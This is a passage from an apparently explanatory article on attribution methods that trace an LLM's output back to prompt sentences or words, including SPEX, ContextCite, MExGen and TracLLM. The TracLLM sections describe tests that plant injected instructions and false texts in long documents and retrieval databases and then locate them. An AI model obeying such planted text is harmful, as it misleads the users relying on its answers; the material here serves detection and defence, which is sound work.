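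SPEX subtracts each coefficient it has decoded from the sums that contain it. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so SPEX decodes again and repeats until it finds nothing new. Three independent sets of random codes give it three chances to isolate each coefficient. The coefficients it has found form the surrogate model, a formula that predicts the value function for any mask:

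predicted v(mask) = sum over the sets S found of (−1)^(number of units of S kept) × F(S)

For a 100-unit prompt, this takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 model runs, or almost three hours at three runs a second. A 1,000-unit prompt takes 43,008 runs. This slow growth with length is the method's main achievement. The method has no advantage on very short prompts. A 14-unit prompt has only 16,384 masks, and running the model on all of them gives exact interactions.

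### What the tests of SPEX found

Kang and colleagues used 160 film reviews, 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from DROP. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage. The units were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the reviews and DROP. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, answered the questions. DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier that generates no text, judged whether the reviews were positive.

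They measure faithfulness by R² on 10,000 random masks per prompt. R² is 1 if the surrogate predicts every score perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average score. In the table, additive methods score only single units (the better of LIME and Banzhaf values), and enumerating methods list every interaction up to some size.

| Prompts | Best additive method | Best enumerating method | SPEX |
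|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | too costly | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | too costly | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | too costly | 0.63 |

The paper summarises the gain over additive methods on long inputs as up to 20%. The gap in R² is 0.21 for reviews of 64 to 127 words but only 0.07 for the longest DROP passages. Where enumeration is feasible, SPEX performs about as well. Shapley values predicted the scores of masked prompts very poorly, with an R² of −17 on the longest reviews. Kang and colleagues find this unsurprising, since Shapley values are meant to add up to the full output's score, not to predict those of masked prompts.

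HotpotQA also comes with human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. For each prompt, Kang and colleagues measured what share of the sentences in the ten strongest interactions had been labelled. SPEX scored higher than two methods that enumerate sets of up to three sentences, and it needed far fewer runs. In one prompt of 128 sentences, the strongest trio it found was the three labelled sentences. However, the labels mark what a person would need, and a model could have answered from other sentences or from memory.

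In the most instructive example, GPT-4o mini, a commercial model from 2024, was given a trolley problem with the dilemma removed. The trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever might cause the reader a strain because they haven't stretched. Asked whether "You should not pull the lever" is true or false, the model wrongly chose false 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the famous version of the problem.

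*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up with rewritten prompts. Replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This is good evidence that blaming "trolley" alone was a mistake. It doesn't show that all four words matter, because the article reports no test that replaced only "pulling" and "lever".

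The same puzzle also shows that models can have similar error rates for different reasons. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly 11.8% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o mini, but its strongest interactions were different and included one among the words "you haven't yet". Deleting the final sentence, about stretching, raised Llama's accuracy to 20.8%, even though that sentence gives a reason for the correct answer.

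### Fitting trees to the masked outputs

Tens of thousands of runs per explanation is too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number by about a factor of ten, using random masks and an off-the-shelf learning method.

ProxySPEX scores the original output under randomly drawn masks and then trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the scores. A decision tree branches on whether particular units are present and outputs a predicted score. Boosting trains many small trees in sequence, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree that branches on one email and then on the other can predict a different score for each combination, so it can represent an interaction without a list of candidate interactions.

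The procedure then computes the Fourier coefficients exactly from the trees by taking half the sum and half the difference of the two branches at each question. For the redundant emails, the branch without the first email ends in −70 or −42, depending on the second. Half the sum is −56 and half the difference is −14. The branch with the first email ends in −42 or −40, which gives −41 and −1. Half the difference between −14 and −1 is (−14 − (−1)) / 2 = −6.5, which is the pair's coefficient in the table above.

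ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients and can refit them to the data. On film reviews and image captions, about 200 coefficients matched the faithfulness of the full set. The tenfold reduction in runs comes from the same two tasks, which used DistilBERT and CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Neither model generates text. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for the reviews and fivefold for the captions, because fitting the trees also takes time.

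ProxySPEX also beat an additive surrogate on HotpotQA and DROP with Llama models, though the paper's main text and appendix differ on which models were used. SPEX often did worse than the additive surrogate on these datasets because the budget was too small for it. For 100 units, the budgets ranged from about 1,300 to 5,300 runs.

Trees can work with so few masks because large interactions tend to be hierarchical. Butler and colleagues took the largest coefficients in each example and checked whether removing one unit from each set gave sets that were also among the largest. More than 80% of these smaller sets were. A tree is built one question at a time, so a pair is easiest to find when at least one of its units has a visible effect alone.

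### Searching the surrogate for the best set to remove

A surrogate costs nothing to query, so software can search it thoroughly for the set of r units whose removal changes the prediction most. ProxySPEX first converts the Fourier coefficients to Möbius interactions, so that the prediction becomes a sum of terms that are switched on when all their units are present. Take the two redundant emails, a and b, and add an unrelated sentence c that contributes 3. Each letter is 1 if the unit is present and 0 if it is not:

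predicted v = −73 + 28a + 28b − 26ab + 3c

The value is −40 with everything present. The best single part to remove is c, which lowers the value to −43, while removing one email lowers it to −42. The best pair to remove is a and b, which lowers it to −70, while removing c and one email lowers it to only −45.

With hundreds of units, trying every set is impossible even on a surrogate. Butler and colleagues therefore replace the product ab with a separate yes-or-no variable, constrained to be 1 exactly when a and b are both 1. This makes the task a linear integer program, a standard optimisation problem with good solvers. With a few hundred terms, solving it takes negligible time compared with running the model. They report that the sets ProxySPEX found changed the model's output over 20% more than those from additive scores.

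The solver finds the best set for the surrogate, which may not be the best for the model. Searching for the most extreme prediction also favours sets where the surrogate is badly wrong. Running the model once without the chosen units would reveal such an error if it is large. JoPA avoids the problem by testing every swap on the model, but it can get stuck when words are redundant, whereas a solver working on the whole formula does not. Starting JoPA from the solver's set would combine the strengths of both.

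Thies and colleagues address the gap between surrogate and model more directly. Their method, ProxySHAP, also fits trees, but then estimates the interactions in the trees' errors and adds them to the trees' own. Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, it had lower error than ProxySPEX, often by a wide margin. The correction works best with fewer than 30 units. For larger inputs it can make the scores worse unless there are very many runs, so the interactions for a long prompt usually still come from the trees alone.

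### AND and OR interactions in two studies from 2026

If three emails have the same date, it takes seven AND interactions to express that any one of them is enough. A single OR interaction can express this, because it counts when at least one of its units is present. Two studies from 2026 split the value function into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that leaves the fewest large terms.

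In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked why trivial changes to a prompt can change a model's answer. They gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. For each template, they computed the interactions among the words of the question and its options, then compared the large ones across templates.

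When the answer changed between templates, about half of the large interactions reversed their sign, and only 3% to 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Most large interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. The study's sensitivity score runs from 0 to 2, and the steadiest of the 50 models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27. An interaction that kept its sign but grew to four and a half times its original size would get about the same score. Interactions among few words were the steadiest. Scores were lower for larger models, instruction-trained models and prompts with worked examples, mostly because these interactions became even steadier.

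This is discouraging for anyone explaining a reply, because an explanation built on the largest interactions might not hold after a change from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". But some of the instability may come from how interactions are calculated. If a new template shifted every masked score by a small independent amount, the Möbius interaction of two words would shift by about twice that amount, and that of eight words by about 16 times. Interactions among more words would then look less stable even if the model treated all combinations with equal consistency.

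Qin and colleagues also cite a theorem that the interactions reproduce the model's score on every mask, and they use it to justify treating the interactions as the model's detailed inference patterns. The theorem holds for any function, even a table of random numbers, because there are as many interactions to adjust as scores to match. It therefore cannot show that the model computes its answer this way. The finding that a few interactions nearly reproduce the scores is better evidence, since that would not happen with random numbers.

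In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared the interactions in different open models when they predict the same next token. They counted an interaction as shared if it appeared in both models with the same sign. Each prediction involved 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 unshared ones, but the shared ones were stronger and mostly involved few words. Among the more advanced models, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the score.

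That percentage probably overstates the agreement because it compares net totals, in which opposing effects cancel. If the shared interactions add up to 6 and the others are +10 and −8, the shared part is 75% of the net total, although the other effects are three times as large ignoring their signs. The researchers regard cancelling interactions as noise, which is possible but needs separate evidence. They also chose target tokens that both models ranked highly, which makes agreement more likely. Because of cost, they used only ten words per prompt and tested no frontier commercial models.

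### How well sparsity and hierarchy hold

The interactions are few compared with the number possible, but many compared with the number of words in the prompt. Lou and colleagues find 50 to 150 interactions per prompt, out of 2,048 possible AND and OR terms for ten words. That is 5 to 15 interactions per word to explain a single token. Qin and colleagues obtain a close match with the top 3% of interactions, which would be about 490 terms for the 13 words of their example question. A computer can use a list that long, but a person reads only the top few and can't be sure that the rest wouldn't change the explanation.

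On generated answers, SPEX also leaves much of the variation unexplained. Its R² on DROP ranges from 0.48 to 0.67, using between 36 and 77 coefficients on average. The search may have missed some large coefficients, or the remaining variation may come from thousands of small ones, in which case the sparsity assumption is false. R² alone can't distinguish between these possibilities. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity.

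Hierarchy is partly built into the Fourier coefficients. If three units add 24 to the score when all are present and nothing otherwise, every subset of them has a coefficient of size 3. Each single unit therefore ranks as high as the trio, even though no unit changes the score on its own. A model that had only such AND effects would pass the hierarchy test easily.

The exceptions are effects that depend on whether the number of units present is odd or even. Double negatives come close. In Kang and colleagues' running example, the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", removing "never" turns praise into criticism, but removing both "never" and "fails" would leave something like praise. If the two words cancelled perfectly, each would have a coefficient of zero and only the pair would have a large one. Splitting on either word first would then not improve a tree's fit. Butler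 and colleagues confirmed this weakness when boosted trees performed poorly in a simulation with ten random sets of five units and no smaller interactions.

### Good fit on random masks and small edits to the prompt

The R² values above come from masks that keep or remove each unit with equal probability. For a prompt of 100 units, nearly all such masks remove between 35 and 65 of them. The chance that a random mask removes three or fewer is about one in 10²⁵, so none of the 10,000 test masks will resemble the prompts that counterfactual explanations describe, which have only a few units removed.

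A surrogate can fit the random masks almost perfectly and still be wrong about the full prompt. Suppose a reply states the total of ten prices, and its log-probability is 30 higher when all ten are present. Only one random mask in 1,024 keeps all ten, so this effect adds only about 0.9 to the variance of the scores. If everything else in the prompt contributes a variance of 100, a surrogate that misses the effect of the prices entirely can still reach an R² of 0.99. It would predict that removing one price from the full prompt hardly changes the log-probability, when it actually lowers it by 30. A surrogate can likewise miss the effect of a fact that the prompt states ten times, because only one mask in 1,024 removes every copy.

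Evidence from outside language models supports this. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) fitted simple surrogates to predictions about rows of a standard table of personal data, generating altered versions of the rows in six ways. Among the controlled variants, the surrogates' scores changed noticeably without a comparable change in how well they predicted new cases. Two surrogates can therefore fit about equally well but explain a prediction differently.

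The removal tests by Kang and colleagues and by Butler and colleagues are more relevant to counterfactuals than R², because they delete the top-ranked units from the full prompt and rerun the model. In both studies, interaction scores did better than additive scores on long inputs. These tests show that the chosen units matter more than the alternatives, but not how accurately the surrogate predicted the drop or whether a smaller set would have done as well.

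Another remedy is to make the surrogate fit best near the real prompt. LIME, a widely used method that fits an additive surrogate, does this by giving more weight to masks that remove little, and *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* applies the same weighting to whole sentences. This would help with the ten prices, where removing one is enough to see the effect, but not with ten copies of a fact, because masks that remove only a few units almost never remove all ten.

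## Finding the responsible passages in a long prompt

A prompt that contains a whole article or a batch of search results may have hundreds of sentences. Leave-one-out scoring then takes hundreds of runs of the model, each on a long text, and interaction methods such as SPEX and ProxySPEX take thousands. Methods that need less computation rely on the fact that a single statement in a reply usually depends on only a few sentences of the prompt. Some estimate every sentence's effect from a small random sample of ablations. Others discard most of the prompt early and examine the rest closely.

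### Estimating many effects from a few ablations

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) explains one statement of the reply at a time. It looks for the sentences in the prompt that led the model to write the statement, which may not be the sentences that support it. For example, a passage that the model misread can lead to an error without supporting it.

ContextCite draws random masks that keep each sentence of the prompt with a probability of one half. For each mask, the model computes the probability p of the statement, given the kept sentences, the question and the earlier part of the reply. ContextCite converts p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), because a linear formula can produce any number, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. For an improbable statement, the logit is almost the same as the log-probability. ContextCite then fits a linear surrogate model:

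predicted logit = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps sentence i and 0 if it removes it, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. A weight of 3 means that, in the surrogate, keeping the sentence multiplies the odds of the statement by about 20.

Fitting 98 weights would normally take at least 98 masks, but ContextCite used only 32 for a 98-sentence prompt. It fits the weights with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works when few sentences matter. The number of masks needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total. If three sentences matter, going from 100 sentences to 10,000 roughly doubles the number of masks.

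Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The prompts averaged 32 sentences for news summaries, 42 for HotpotQA and 166 for questions about Wikipedia articles. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the drop in the statement's log-probability. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of removing random sets of sentences. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. Attention-based scores came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

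The researchers estimate that explaining a reply takes 32 times as much compute as generating it, and the same runs can be used to explain every statement in the reply. How much compute this saves over leave-one-out depends on the prompt's length. It saves none for a 32-sentence news article, since leave-one-out takes 33 runs.

### What a linear fit shows about joint effects

A linear fit handles redundancy better than leave-one-out because each mask removes about half the prompt. In the invented example of the two emails, a linear fit to all four masks gives each email a weight of 15, so both rank highly, while leave-one-out gives each a score of 2.

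But the price and the quantity also get weights of 15. With only two units, the weights equal the Shapley values and likewise do not show how the units combine.

More copies of a fact make the weights harder to estimate, because random masks rarely remove all of them. With five copies, there is a 36% chance that none of 32 random masks removes every copy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linearity to fail when many sentences contain the same information. They suggest testing the surrogate on a few extra masks, but those masks are also unlikely to remove every copy.

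ContextCite can also miss the source of a statement that follows from an earlier one. Suppose the prompt gives a man's year of birth and the reply is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The model scores the second sentence with the first already in its context, so removing the year from the prompt may not change the score. Scoring the two sentences together would avoid this.

### Starting with large units

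*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* describes MExGen, which scores large units of the prompt first and splits only the most important ones. For example, it might score every sentence, split the top few into words, and then score the remaining sentences and the new words together. This gives the user fine detail on the most important parts without a separate model run for every word in the prompt.

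At each level, MExGen can use leave-one-out or one of two methods that remove several units together, L-SHAP and C-LIME. L-SHAP estimates Shapley values from combinations of neighbouring units. C-LIME fits a linear surrogate, as ContextCite does, but each mask removes only a few units, and the number of masks is a small multiple of the number of units. Like LIME's weighting, these small removals help the surrogate fit well near the real prompt, but they miss facts that the prompt repeats many times.

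Many commercial models return only text, without probabilities. For these models, MExGen generates a new reply to each ablated prompt and uses its similarity to the original reply as the value function. It can compare the two replies' meanings, for example with SentenceBERT, or have another model judge whether the original reply implies the new one. These measures can give different explanations than log-probability does. On news summaries by DistilBART, a small summarisation model, rankings based on log-probability correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings based on text comparison.

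The researchers tested MExGen on eight combinations of model and dataset, removing the highest-ranked units until a fifth of the text was gone. In seven of the eight, removing MExGen's choices changed the output more than removing those of PartitionSHAP, an existing method that had at least as many runs. The choice of scoring method within MExGen mattered much less. For Llama-3-8B on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about single paragraphs, MExGen scored 56.4 with C-LIME, 57.0 with L-SHAP and 54.9 with leave-one-out, while PartitionSHAP scored 38.5 (higher is better). In this case, removing units together added little over removing them one at a time, perhaps because a single paragraph rarely repeats information.

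*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) keeps leave-one-out scores but computes them with less computation. One shortcut reuses the model's intermediate results for the text before the removed sentence, which makes scoring about 1.6 times faster in practice. Another scores whole paragraphs first, then scores sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs. On HotpotQA, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. A third uses a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's reply. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version.

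Together, the shortcuts can make scoring more than 300 times faster. Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by how well a method recovers the sentences with unusually high leave-one-out scores on the large model. AttriBoT beats ContextCite on this measure for the same amount of computation, but ContextCite estimates a different quantity, a sentence's average effect over many masks. Even if AttriBoT reproduced leave-one-out scores perfectly, it could miss facts that the prompt repeats, as leave-one-out does. If two paragraphs state the same fact, both may score low, and AttriBoT may discard them before it examines any of their sentences.

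### Searching by groups

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) also narrows the search in stages, but its scores can detect passages that jointly affect the output. The user chooses K, the number of passages to return. TracLLM repeatedly divides the prompt in half until it has more than K groups of passages. It scores the groups, keeps the K highest-scoring ones and splits each of those in half. It repeats these steps until every group is a single passage.

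With 200 passages and K = 5, the search starts with eight groups of 25. It then scores at most ten groups in each of five further rounds, as the largest group shrinks from 13 passages to 7, 4, 2 and 1. Estimating Shapley values from 20 random orders takes about one run per group per order, or up to 1,160 runs. Scoring the 200 passages directly would take 4,000 runs. The later runs are also much shorter, because the rejected passages are no longer in the prompt.

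TracLLM combines three scores. The first, the single-text score, is the probability of the original output when one group is the only context. The second is the leave-one-out score, and the third is a modified Shapley value that averages only the largest fifth of a group's effects over the random orders. In the invented synergistic case, this modification raises the price's value from 15 to 29, which is the price's effect when it is added after the quantity.

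The modified values help to find passages but no longer divide the credit correctly. The price and the quantity would get a total of 58, although their joint effect is 30. TracLLM runs a separate search with each kind of score, doubles the leave-one-out scores, and then gives each passage the highest score it received.

### When every passage is needed and when any one suffices

Wang and colleagues analyse two idealised cases. In a unanimity game, the model produces the output only if every passage in a set is present. For example, the model needs both "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. In an existence game, any one passage in the set is enough, as when several passages give the same date.

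Suppose the value function is 1 if the model produces the original output and 0 otherwise, and the set has m passages, where m is at least 2. The table gives the score of each passage in the set. All other passages score 0.

| Scoring method | Unanimity game | Existence game |
|---|---|---|
| Single-text | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/m | 1/m |
| Linear fit to all masks | 1/2^(m − 1) | 1/2^(m − 1) |

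Single-text scoring fails in the unanimity game because no passage is enough by itself. Leave-one-out fails in the existence game because any remaining passage is enough. Taking the higher of the two scores for each passage finds the whole set in both games. Shapley values also find it in both. If the m passages in the set are added one at a time, each passage changes the output in one of every m orders, when it is added last in the unanimity game or first in the existence game. The weights of a linear fit are also positive, but they shrink quickly as the set grows. With ten passages, each weight is 1/512, while each Shapley value is 1/10.

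Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with exact Shapley values returns the whole set in both games, as long as K is at least m. A group's Shapley value is positive if it contains a passage from the set, because adding the group changes the output in some orders, and 0 otherwise, because adding it never does. At most m groups can have positive values, and the search keeps the K groups with the highest values, so it never discards a group that contains a passage from the set.

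The proof requires exact Shapley values, but sampling random orders only estimates them. In an existence game with five passages, a given passage gets credit only when it comes before the other four. It gets no credit 33% of the time with five random orders, and about 1% of the time with 20.

Many prompts combine the two games. Suppose the reply needs a quantity and a price, and the prompt gives the price twice. If the quantity and one copy of the price fall into the same group, that group is enough to produce the reply. Adding the group with the other copy then never changes the output, so its Shapley value is 0 and TracLLM may discard it. If the price were wrong, a user who corrected only the copy that TracLLM returned would leave the error in the other copy.

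### What the tests of TracLLM found

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and prompts with planted text, so the researchers knew which passages a method should find. In one test, they inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five random places in a long document. They used 100 documents from each of three datasets, whose average document lengths ranged from about 10,600 to 18,400 words, and split each document into 100-word passages. In the other test, they added five false texts per question to a database, from which a search retrieved 50 passages.

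Every method returned five passages. Precision is the share of these that contained planted text. The table shows results for one dataset from each test, with the computing time per output.

| Method | Planted instructions (MuSiQue) | False texts (Natural Questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.06, 9 s | 0.11, 2 s |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17, 192 s | 0.24, 33 s |
| Shapley values, 5 or 10 orders | 0.68, 456 s | 0.82, 152 s |
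| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72, 411 s | 0.83, 180 s |
| Single-text | 0.94, 4 s | 0.87, 2 s |
| TracLLM | 0.94, 404 s | 0.89, 144 s |

These results resemble those of an existence game, since each planted text could usually produce the wrong answer by itself. Leave-one-out fails, and single-text scoring nearly matches TracLLM with about 1% of the computation. The ideal game also predicts the precision of Shapley values well. With five random orders, Shapley values should find about 67% of five interchangeable passages, and their precision on MuSiQue was 0.68. With 20 orders, their precision rose to 0.95, but the running time rose to 1,876 seconds. TracLLM's advantage over Shapley values is therefore mainly speed.

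ContextCite's result is consistent with its developers' report that it ranked planted text first more than 95% of the time. Their handcrafted prompts each contained one planted sentence, while the prompts in the table contained up to five interchangeable passages. Of 500 random masks, only about 16 would remove all five.

Single-text scoring does much worse than TracLLM when the model needs two planted passages together. In a test with GPT-4o mini, one passage supplied a wrong answer and another directed the model to use it. Single-text scoring found 14% of the planted passages and TracLLM found 95%. When the planted text was false information in a database, the figures were 36% and 91%. This comparison omits leave-one-out scoring, which should also succeed when both passages are necessary, so it does not show how much the rest of TracLLM contributes.

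For a long prompt, it would make sense to begin with single-text scoring, which takes seconds, and remove the passages it finds. If the model still gives the same answer, or no passage scores highly, the slower search is worth the extra time.

### Tracing planted text

After someone notices a suspicious answer, investigators can use these methods to find the text that caused it. Wang and colleagues planted three instructions per document and removed the five passages that TracLLM ranked highest. The share of prompts that produced the planted answer fell from 77% to 3% on MuSiQue and from 96% to 2% on NarrativeQA, a dataset of long stories. When they planted false texts for HotpotQA questions instead, the share fell from 68% to 19%, close to the 17% without any planted text.

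This is direct counterfactual evidence about the five passages as a set, although some of them were probably harmless. If an attacker has planted more than K passages, the user can remove the first K and repeat the search until the answer changes. With ten planted instructions, this took 2.11 searches on average.

A high score is evidence that a passage influenced the output, but the passage may not be an attack. When Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a protester's self-immolation rather than to the text researchers had planted. The model also refused when the planted text was removed, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause. Someone still has to read the high-scoring passages and decide whether they belong in the prompt.

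The model that scores an output may also differ from the one that wrote it. Google's search tool advised a user to add glue to pizza sauce, and the likely source was a joke on Reddit. TracLLM identified this joke among 303 comments, but it used Llama-3.1-8B to score the advice. The result shows which comment makes the advice most probable for Llama, and is only indirect evidence about Google's model.

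### Learning to predict the source

Training a separate network in advance can avoid rerunning the model for each explanation. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* does this for models that return only text. Its first network assigns each prompt-reply pair an energy, which is lower when the two fit together. It learns by contrasting the target model's real replies with replies by people or other models and with mismatched pieces of prompts and replies.

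A second network, the interpreter, learns to select the prompt sentences behind a chosen part of the reply. Its training minimises

E(selected sentences, target) − E(remaining sentences, target) + λ × (size of the selection)

where E is the energy and λ sets the penalty for selecting too much. The first term favours sentences that fit the target. The second discourages leaving relevant sentences behind, so if two emails give the same date, selecting only one should be costly. The objective therefore scores a set as a whole. The complete system has 181 million parameters, of which about 71 million are trainable, and explains a reply in one pass without calling the target model.

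The target models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o mini. The prompts were general, medical and legal questions, and lists of facts to turn into biographies. In one check, the energy network had to distinguish a sentence that supported a statement from one that only shared its topic. It was correct in 95.4% of 500 cases, compared with 57.2% for a version trained only to recognise the target model's style.

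This is good evidence that the network recognises support, but a sentence can support a statement without having led the model to write it. The same limit applies to the comparisons with other explainers. On the questions answered by GPT-4o mini, the interpreter's first choice was among Gemini 2.5 Flash's top choices 75% of the time, but both may be picking sentences that look relevant. Training can include the target model's answers to shortened prompts, which give some evidence of what removing text does, but this step is optional. The researchers describe the method as observational, not causal.

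### Averaging over every possible token

The attribution score of Shilpika and colleagues takes the opposite approach and spends a great deal of computation on each token. With t standing for any token that could fill the position, the score is:

A = log [ P(reply | prompt) / Σₜ P(t | rest of prompt) × P(reply | prompt with t) ]

A language model predicts from left to right, so it does not directly provide P(t | rest of prompt). By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to P(t | earlier text) × P(later text | earlier text, t), and the model can compute both factors. A negative score for a token means that the reply would on average be more probable with other tokens in its place. When Llama-3.2-1B gave a muddled answer to a prompt that began with "Passage", part of that word had a negative score. Replacing the word with "Sentence" led to a more coherent answer.

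The researchers also measure how uncertain the model is about each token given the rest of the prompt. This helps interpret a low leave-one-out score. If a token scores near zero and the model could easily have guessed it, the rest of the prompt may already supply its information. If the model could not have guessed it, the token is probably irrelevant to the reply. This distinction is only suggestive, since a word like "the" is easy to guess but may also be irrelevant. It also does not show which other words supply the information.

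Shilpika and colleagues tested seven short prompts on eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The method would be hard to use on a long prompt, because the exact average covers the model's whole vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of tokens, at every position. Extending it to sets of tokens would be harder still, because with a vocabulary of 50,000, the average for a single pair would cover 2.5 billion combinations.

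## The smallest part of a prompt that still gives the same answer

Someone checking a model's answer needs to see enough of the prompt to produce that answer, which can be a different part from the one they would need to remove to change it.

A set of prompt units is sufficient if the model still gives the original output, or an equivalent one, when the experimenter removes everything except those units and the question. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A set is counterfactual if removing it from the full prompt changes the output, and it is minimal if removing any smaller part of it would not.

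In the earlier example of two emails that give the same delivery date, each email alone is a minimal sufficient set, but the only minimal counterfactual set is the pair. For the price and the quantity, the only minimal sufficient set is the pair, and each alone is a minimal counterfactual set. The table also includes a mixed case, in which the prompt states the price twice.

| What the answer needs (invented) | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal counterfactual sets |
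|---|---|---|
| A date, given in emails A and B | {A}, {B} | {A, B} |
| A price P and a quantity Q | {P, Q} | {P}, {Q} |
| A quantity Q and a price, given in P1 and P2 | {Q, P1}, {Q, P2} | {Q}, {P1, P2} |

### How each kind of set determines the other

In every row, each counterfactual set shares at least one unit with each sufficient set. This follows if monotonicity holds, meaning that when some units are enough to reproduce the answer, those units plus any others are also enough. In that case, removing a set R changes the answer exactly when R shares a unit with every sufficient set.

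- Suppose R misses some sufficient set S. Removing R then leaves all of S in the prompt, perhaps with other text. S alone gives the answer and the other text does not undo it, so the answer stays the same.
- Suppose R overlaps every sufficient set. If the text left after removing R still gave the answer, that text would itself be a sufficient set. But R cannot overlap text that remains after its own removal, so this is impossible and the answer must change.

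Only the first half uses monotonicity.

A hitting set of a list of sets is a set that overlaps every set in the list. The minimal counterfactual sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets, and a similar argument shows the reverse. In the mixed case, the minimal hitting sets of {Q, P1} and {Q, P2} are {Q} and {P1, P2}. Anyone with a complete list of one kind can work out the other without running the model again. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that the same units always appear in both lists.

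Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, set out this duality for machine learning models, building on Reiter's 1980s work on reasoning about faults. In their example, a decision tree predicts whether someone will read or skip an item. It predicts "read" for a short item if the thread is new or the author is known. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, the paper gives "short, new thread" as the only minimal sufficient set, but "short, known author" is sufficient too. The duality makes this slip easy to catch, because if the paper's set were the only one, changing the thread alone would change the prediction, and it doesn't.

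The duality always holds in this literature because of how it defines sufficiency. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a set of features as sufficient if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. Fixing more features leaves fewer inputs to check, so adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that this is no longer guaranteed if the prediction only has to stay the same with some chosen probability. A test on a prompt is weaker still, because it tries only one alternative, in which the other text is absent. Whether adding text can change the answer then depends on the model.

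### When added text undoes an answer

Suppose a prompt asks for the day of a meeting and contains three sentences:

- A: "The meeting is on Tuesday."
- B: "Correction: the meeting is on Thursday."
- C: "Please ignore the correction. It was a mistake."

| Sentences kept (invented) | Answer |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | Tuesday |
| A and C | Tuesday |
| A | Tuesday |
| A and B | Thursday |

No set without A gives Tuesday, so {A} is the only minimal sufficient set. The overlap rule then predicts that removing sentences changes the answer only if A is among them, but removing C alone changes the answer to Thursday. A reader who sees only sentence A would not learn that the prompt contained a correction or that another sentence cancelled it.

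The half of the proof that doesn't use monotonicity still holds, so removing a set that overlaps every sufficient set always changes the answer. Without monotonicity, removing other sets may also change the answer, and a list of sufficient sets doesn't identify them.

Even irrelevant text can weaken an answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put sentences in front of "The capital of Germany is" and recorded the logit of "Berlin", the model's raw score for that word before it converts scores to probabilities. The false sentence "The capital of Germany is Munich" lowered the logit by 2.6, and an irrelevant sentence about computers performing mathematical simulations lowered it by 2.3. These drops do not show that the model stopped answering "Berlin".

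Two studies also give direct evidence that adding irrelevant text can change a model's answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before test questions. GPT-5.4's average accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro fell by only 2.1 percentage points, because most questions were barely affected and some improved. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, it fell by 26.2 points, after a correction for random sampling. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 10 points on its worst-affected tenth. Both models answered without a reasoning phase, and allowing one reduced the problem but did not remove it. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a more ordinary prompt, in which a small model received the passage containing the answer alongside distracting passages. The model was less accurate than with the answer passage alone, wherever that passage appeared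 in the prompt.

### How BLIP finds a sufficient set

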